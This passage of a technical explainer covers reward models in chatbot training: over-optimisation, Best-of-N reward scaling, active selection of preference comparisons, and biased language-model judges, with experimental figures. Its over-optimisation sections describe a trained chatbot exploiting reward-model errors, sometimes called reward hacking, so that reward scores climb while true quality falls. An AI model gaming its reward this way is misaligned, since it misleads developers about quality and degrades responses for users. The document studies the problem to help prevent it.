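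Much of that gain may come from moving the reference point rather than from the weights. Standard training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, but Ackermann and colleagues updated this reference point at each stage. In a single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement. To keep the weights stable, they also raised them to the power of 0.001, which shrinks a billionfold difference between weights to about 2%. The results support retraining in stages more clearly than they support the weighting.

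The recency of prompts can also matter. Meta trained the same starting chatbot on prompts from either the latest version's traffic or earlier versions' traffic, and the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. This test changed the prompts used to train the chatbot, not the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Optimisation finds the overrated responses

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response is overrated by about 1.8 on average. The same selection effect inflates the score of a company's best private variant on Chatbot Arena. With a reward model, it occurs for every prompt, and training teaches the chatbot to write more responses like the top-scoring ones.

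If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring response is actually 1.25 better than average and is overrated by another 1.25. With 256 responses, both figures rise to about 2.0. Errors of this kind exaggerate the improvement, but the chosen responses still get better as there are more to choose from.

Quality falls only if the search reaches responses where the errors outgrow the real differences in quality. In the length example, suppose each extra token adds 0.005 to the reward but makes a long response worse by 0.002. Every further 100 tokens would then raise the reward by 0.5 and lower the quality by 0.2. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

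They usually measure it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the pairs that train a smaller reward model, and its scores can later serve as the "true" quality of any response. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the smaller models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

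For each amount of data, the researchers recorded the highest true gain at any number of candidates. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so the returns from more data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this experiment's 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

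The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that randomly reversed about a third of the labels, which again suggests that random errors are not the main danger. Their theory assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and human judges to future work.

Higher reward model scores can even accompany worse responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each selecting from up to 405 responses. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave the responses it selected the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated those responses lowest.

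Meta seems to have seen over-optimisation in a public product. Its reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a week-long test with real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues at Meta concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Version 12 also used many more emojis, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 used many more too and had raised engagement by 18.2%.

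Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains shrink with each round.

### What carries over from ranking studies

Over-optimisation does not show that the comparisons were collected badly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a checklist instead of pairwise comparisons. In its medical test, true performance peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the reward kept rising to 72%. Any imperfect reward can fail this way, so the experiments with gold models show how errors grow under optimisation, but not where those errors came from.

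The stretched scales found in studies of adaptive judging don't directly apply to preference data, because a response that is compared only once has no later opponents. Instead, the policy adapts to earlier results, which changes the responses available to compare. None of the studies described here measures how much bias this adds.

The case that position effects matter is stronger. Researchers have measured them in both human and language-model judges, and a reward model cannot distinguish a win due to position from a win due to quality. But it is still an inference that a position effect leads to a preference for length. To test this directly, researchers could show the same pairs to two groups of annotators, with random order for one group and the longer response always on the left for the other. They could then train a reward model on each group's verdicts and compare the two models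 to see how much reward per token the display order created.

### Does anything matter except the order?

Some of these distortions are harmless if a developer needs only the order of responses to one prompt. Best-of-N selection, for example, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or doubling them all, does not change which response is kept. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies how well a response's rank within a fixed set of candidates matches its true usefulness.

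The way developers build pairs can change the size of the rewards a great deal while leaving their order intact. Many developers sample $N$ responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs if the judge never makes a mistake. In the simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random draw from the same chatbot. If each individual response is rare, their formula gives a reward of approximately

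$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the chatbot's responses that are no better than $y$. A response at the 90th percentile then scores 0.59 logits above the median response when $N$ is 2, and 8.8 logits above it when $N$ is 16. The order is correct in both cases.

The size of the reward gap can matter in reinforcement learning. A common form of training multiplies a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If $\beta$ is 1 and the two responses started out equally likely, the better one ends up 1.8 times as likely as the other when $N$ is 2 and about 6,700 times as likely when $N$ is 16. Larger gaps therefore have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Some training methods, including the one Meta adopted during this project, typically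 divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform scaling.

Errors tied to features change the order of responses, so neither best-of-N selection nor rescaling protects against them. With a length bias of 0.005 logits per token, a response that is 300 tokens longer gains 1.5 logits and ranks above one that is 1 logit better. RM-Bench tests only the order of responses to the same prompt, and the model with the original weights still got most of the Hard comparisons wrong.

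Developers also use rewards to compare different prompts, although comparing responses to the same prompt can't establish a common zero point across prompts. Meta adds the best response to a prompt to its training data only if the response's reward exceeds a fixed threshold. Meta also used low average rewards to look for difficult prompts, but found that these often reflected style or conversation length instead of difficulty. It now also looks for prompts whose responses vary widely in reward, a measure that doesn't depend on the zero point.

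## Does active selection of comparisons improve reward models?

Active selection can produce a better reward model from the same number of labels, but the gain depends on the selection rule and on where the labels come from. Rules that use how two responses differ in their features did well in most tests. The simplest rule, which picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, did worse than random choice in a large test on real human votes. Most other experiments used labels from a program instead of people.

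### What each rule looks for

A developer usually has far more pairs of responses than annotators can judge. Under active selection, the developer uses the current reward model to help choose each new batch of pairs.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the simple model described earlier. Let $z_k$ be the difference in features between the two responses in pair $k$, and $p_k$ the predicted chance that the first one wins. The labels' information about the weights is the matrix

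$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\, z_k z_k^{\top}$$

As before, the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is largest for near-even pairs. But a label also gives more information about the weights when the responses differ more. Comparing two identical responses gives no information about the weights, even though the pair is a perfect tie.

Maximum-uncertainty selection, or entropy sampling, uses only $p_k$ and picks the pairs for which it is closest to 50%. Expected information gain is the amount by which a label should reduce uncertainty about the weights, averaged over all the weights that are still plausible. D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which minimizes the size of the region of plausible weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies D-optimal design to neural reward models by treating the inputs to the last layer as the features.

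For example, suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and warmth. From earlier labels, the developer estimates a weight of 1.0 logits per unit for accuracy, with a standard error of 0.10, and 0.5 logits per unit for warmth, with a standard error of 0.32. The developer can collect only one more label.

| Pair | Extra accuracy of first response | Extra warmth | Estimated gap (logits) | Standard error of gap | First response wins | Increase in determinant |
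|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% | 0.4% |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 73% | 7.9% |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 1.30 | 99% | 1.1% |

Maximum uncertainty picks A, although its two responses are almost identical. D-optimal design and expected information gain both pick B, which tests the poorly known weight for warmth and still has an uncertain outcome. These two rules generally agree once the weights are fairly well known.

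Other rules would pick C. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) chooses the pair whose gap has the largest standard error, even if its outcome is nearly certain. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method that combines the unpredictability of the language model's output with the certainty of its implied preference, and the certainty part favours large gaps. The paper tests this method with direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and reports faster learning and a better final chatbot.

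Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual designs use labels on gaps whose sign is already clear. In the example, C's gap is 5.0 give or take 2.5, so its winner is hardly in doubt. Their method instead chooses labels to shrink the largest ratio of a gap's standard error to its size. The most useful label may be on a pair other than the closest one. A label on B reduces the variance of A's estimated gap by 7%, because both gaps depend on the weight for warmth, while a label on A reduces it by only 0.4%. Zhao and Jun report gains on real preference datasets, but their theory assumes that labels follow the fitted model and that no pair is exactly tied.

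### Experiments on selection rules

Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail badly. For example, in a set of 1,000 prompts, 999 might depend on one feature and the last mainly on another. A random sample of 50 would miss the last one 95% of the time, and the reward model may then prefer the wrong response to it. Their method would select that prompt because uncertainty is greatest there. But the proof measures a reward model's performance on its worst prompt, and average performance over all 1,000 would hardly change.

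The table summarises their experiments and two others.

| Experiment | Pairs | Source of labels | Result | Trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | 5,000 from IMDb | Sentiment classifier | 250 active labels gave higher accuracy than 2,000 random ones | Won 60:40 with 500 active labels against 2,000 random ones |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | 8,000 from Anthropic's HH data | Apparently people | Higher accuracy than random choice with equal numbers of labels | Won 60:40 with 2,000 labels each |
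| Shen and colleagues | Responses to 40,000 HH prompts | Existing reward models | D-optimal design beat six other methods; no figure for labels saved | None; tested by picking the best of 500 responses |
| Jayasinghe and colleagues | 5 to 25 simulated items | Thurstone's model | Maximum uncertainty beat random choice at low and moderate noise; no figure for labels saved | None |

In the film-review test, active selection needed at most an eighth as many labels as random choice, and the advantage carried over to the trained chatbot. But the chatbot was a version of GPT-2, and its only task was to write positive reviews. For the dialogue test, Das and colleagues built the pool so that 56% of its pairs were close, compared with 43% in the data they drew on, and they say that random choice is more likely to do badly in such a pool. A reward model, not people, decided which chatbot's responses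 were better.

Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design was more stable than the alternatives and did better with small batches and frequent retraining. Every selection rule also did better when the pairs could contain responses to different prompts, and maximum uncertainty improved the most. A reward model can compare a recipe with a mathematical proof as easily as two recipes, but people might find the mixed pair hard to judge.

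In three of the four experiments, a program produced every label. If the program gives each response a single number, its labels can't contain the cycles, position effects or differences of taste found in human judgments. The sentiment classifier always chose the response with the higher score, so even the closest pairs got a correct label. Pukdee and colleagues proved that when human preferences don't fit the model, the selection rule changes the scores that the fitted model converges to as data grows. Labels generated from the model being fitted, or from a very similar one, hide this problem.

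### How selection can expose a judge's bias

Language-model judges can label many more pairs than people can, but their preferences may differ from people's. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can make this difference matter more.

Let $\delta$ be the judge's error on a pair, meaning its probability of choosing the first response minus the human probability. The average of $\delta z$ shows how the errors line up with the features. If this average is not zero, a fit that treats the judge's labels as human will approach the wrong weights, however many labels it uses. Let $\omega$ be the number of times more often the rule selects a pair than random choice would. Then

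$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[\delta z] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\delta z] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta z\big]$$

The last term is the effect of selection. Suppose people don't care about warmth, but the judge picks the warmer response 60% of the time on everyday questions and 40% of the time on technical ones. With an even mix of questions, the errors cancel and warmth correctly gets a weight of zero. If the selection rule picks everyday questions 80% of the time, the warmer response wins 56% of the time. When the responses differ by one unit of warmth, the fitted weight on warmth is then 0.24 logits per unit.

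Calibrating the judge against human votes beforehand may not prevent this, because a calibration that holds for the original mix of pairs can fail for the selected mix. Du and colleagues instead treat the judge's log-odds as the human preference plus a deviation, and use some human labels to estimate both at once. But the judge's labels can't separate the two if they rise and fall together across the selected pairs.

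In one of their examples, with a human weight $\theta$ and a deviation $a$, one choice of numbers gives the judge log-odds of $4\theta + 2a$ on the first type of pair and $2\theta - 4a$ on the second. The first type seems to provide four times as much information about $\theta$, so a rule that ignores the deviation collects every judge label on that type. Those labels measure only the sum $4\theta + 2a$, so they add no information about $\theta$ beyond what the human labels provide. The best design collects a third of the judge labels on the second type. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, the rule that ignores the deviation has 2.1 times the expected loss of the best design.

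Nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) counts only the information about human preferences that remains after estimating the judge's deviation. It also gives more weight to errors that would change which responses a chatbot favours.

The method first has to learn what form the deviation takes, using $m$ earlier pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. With $n$ new judge labels, the expected loss is approximately

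$$\frac{\Phi}{n} + \frac{C}{m}$$

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinks as new labels arrive. The second comes from errors, including any systematic ones, in the learned description of the judge, and new labels don't reduce it. Both constants depend on which pairs the rule selects. In one constructed example, the two terms are equal when there are four times as many new labels as earlier pairs.

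NAOD can therefore do worse than the same design without the adjustment when there are few earlier pairs. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, it did worse with 240 earlier pairs, about the same with 960, and better with 1,920.

### Results on Chatbot Arena votes

Du and colleagues then tested the rules on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with human votes and verdicts from 17 language-model judges. They averaged the results over 15 random splits of the data and 15 budgets, which ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret is the loss from choosing responses by the fitted reward instead of by a reference reward fitted to human votes.

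| Labels added to the starting model | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on new human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge, maximum uncertainty | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Human and judge, random choice | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human and judge, NAOD without the adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Human and judge, D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Human and judge, NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

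Selecting pairs by maximum uncertainty did worse than adding no labels. A likely reason is that it picked many pairs like A, whose responses barely differ, so the judge's labels added little to the few human labels.

NAOD reduced regret by 59% compared with random choice and by 19% compared with D-optimal design. Its advantage over D-optimal design disappeared in two of the settings with 1,024 judge labels. It helped most with judges whose deviations were hardest to separate from human preferences, such as the base version of Llama 3 8B.

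The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. NAOD predicted new human votes 0.05 percentage points more accurately than choosing comparisons at random did (95% interval −0.07 to 0.17). Its predicted probabilities were slightly but reliably better. Du and colleagues didn't train a chatbot, so it is unclear whether the lower regret would produce better responses.

The budgets also leave out the 8,575 earlier pairs used to learn the judges' deviations. The reference reward came from the human votes on those pairs, so a developer who had those votes could use the reference as the reward model. The experiment therefore shows which rule makes the best use of extra judge labels, but it doesn't show that NAOD reduces the total number of human labels needed.

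### Are close pairs worth asking about?

A close pair is informative if its labels follow the model, but a small bias can decide its outcome. In the earlier example, suppose the current weights are correct, but the first response in each pair always gains 0.3 logits from its position. If the weight for accuracy stays at 1, enough labels on pairs like B would move the weight for warmth from 0.5 to 0.65. Enough labels on pairs like A would move it to −0.25, and the reward model would start to penalise warmth. The shift is larger for A because its responses differ by only 0.4 units of warmth, compared with two units in B.

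Much of this damage comes from the similarity of the two responses, not from the tie. Suppose the first response is better by 2 units of accuracy but worse by 4 units of warmth. This pair is also a tie, but the position effect would move the weight for warmth by only 0.08. Labeling this pair would increase the determinant by 41%, about five times as much as labeling B.

Annotators are likely to disagree about ties between very different responses, since some will care more about accuracy and others about warmth. Selecting these pairs because they look like the best ones to ask about therefore increases the influence of whichever group happens to be judging.

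The experimental results are mixed. Maximum uncertainty did well in most of Jayasinghe and colleagues' simulations but badly on the Arena votes. Language-model judges are less consistent on close pairs when the order of the answers is swapped. It would be useful to test whether this is also true of people by having annotators judge each rule's selected pairs twice, once in each order.

Random errors did little harm in one test. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of ten items at moderate noise, using maximum-uncertainty selection. About 2 of the 45 pairs ended up in the wrong order, whether or not 30% of the outcomes were replaced with coin tosses. A judge biased in the same direction in 30% of its verdicts could do much more harm.

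### Keeping a random share

A simple safeguard is to choose some pairs at random. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested this with 15 items and 450 comparisons. Choosing every pair by maximum uncertainty covered only 49% of the 105 possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random raised this to 72%.

The final rankings were about as accurate with the random share as without it, or slightly less accurate. But the outcomes in this test were generated from the Bradley-Terry model, so the pairs that weren't compared followed the model too. The test suggests that a random share barely reduces accuracy, but it can't show how much one helps when the model is wrong.

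Choosing some comparisons at random can also support inverse-probability weighting. If a tenth are chosen at random, no comparison needs a weight above 10 to represent the whole pool. But if the rule always picks the top-scoring pair for the rest, those top-scoring pairs get almost no weight, and the weighted fit depends almost entirely on the random tenth. Weighting is therefore more useful when the rule samples pairs with probabilities that rise gradually with their scores.

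The randomly chosen share of comparisons is probably most useful for auditing the reward model. If people judge 500 pairs drawn at random from the whole pool, a developer can measure the model's accuracy across that pool to within about 4 percentage points.

Detecting a judge's bias under selection requires a random sample of the pairs that the rule selected. In the warmth example, the judge prefers the warmer response in 56% of the selected pairs, while people prefer it in 50%. With 500 human labels on those pairs, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. A sample from the whole pool could fail to reveal the bias, because the judge's errors cancel out across the pool.
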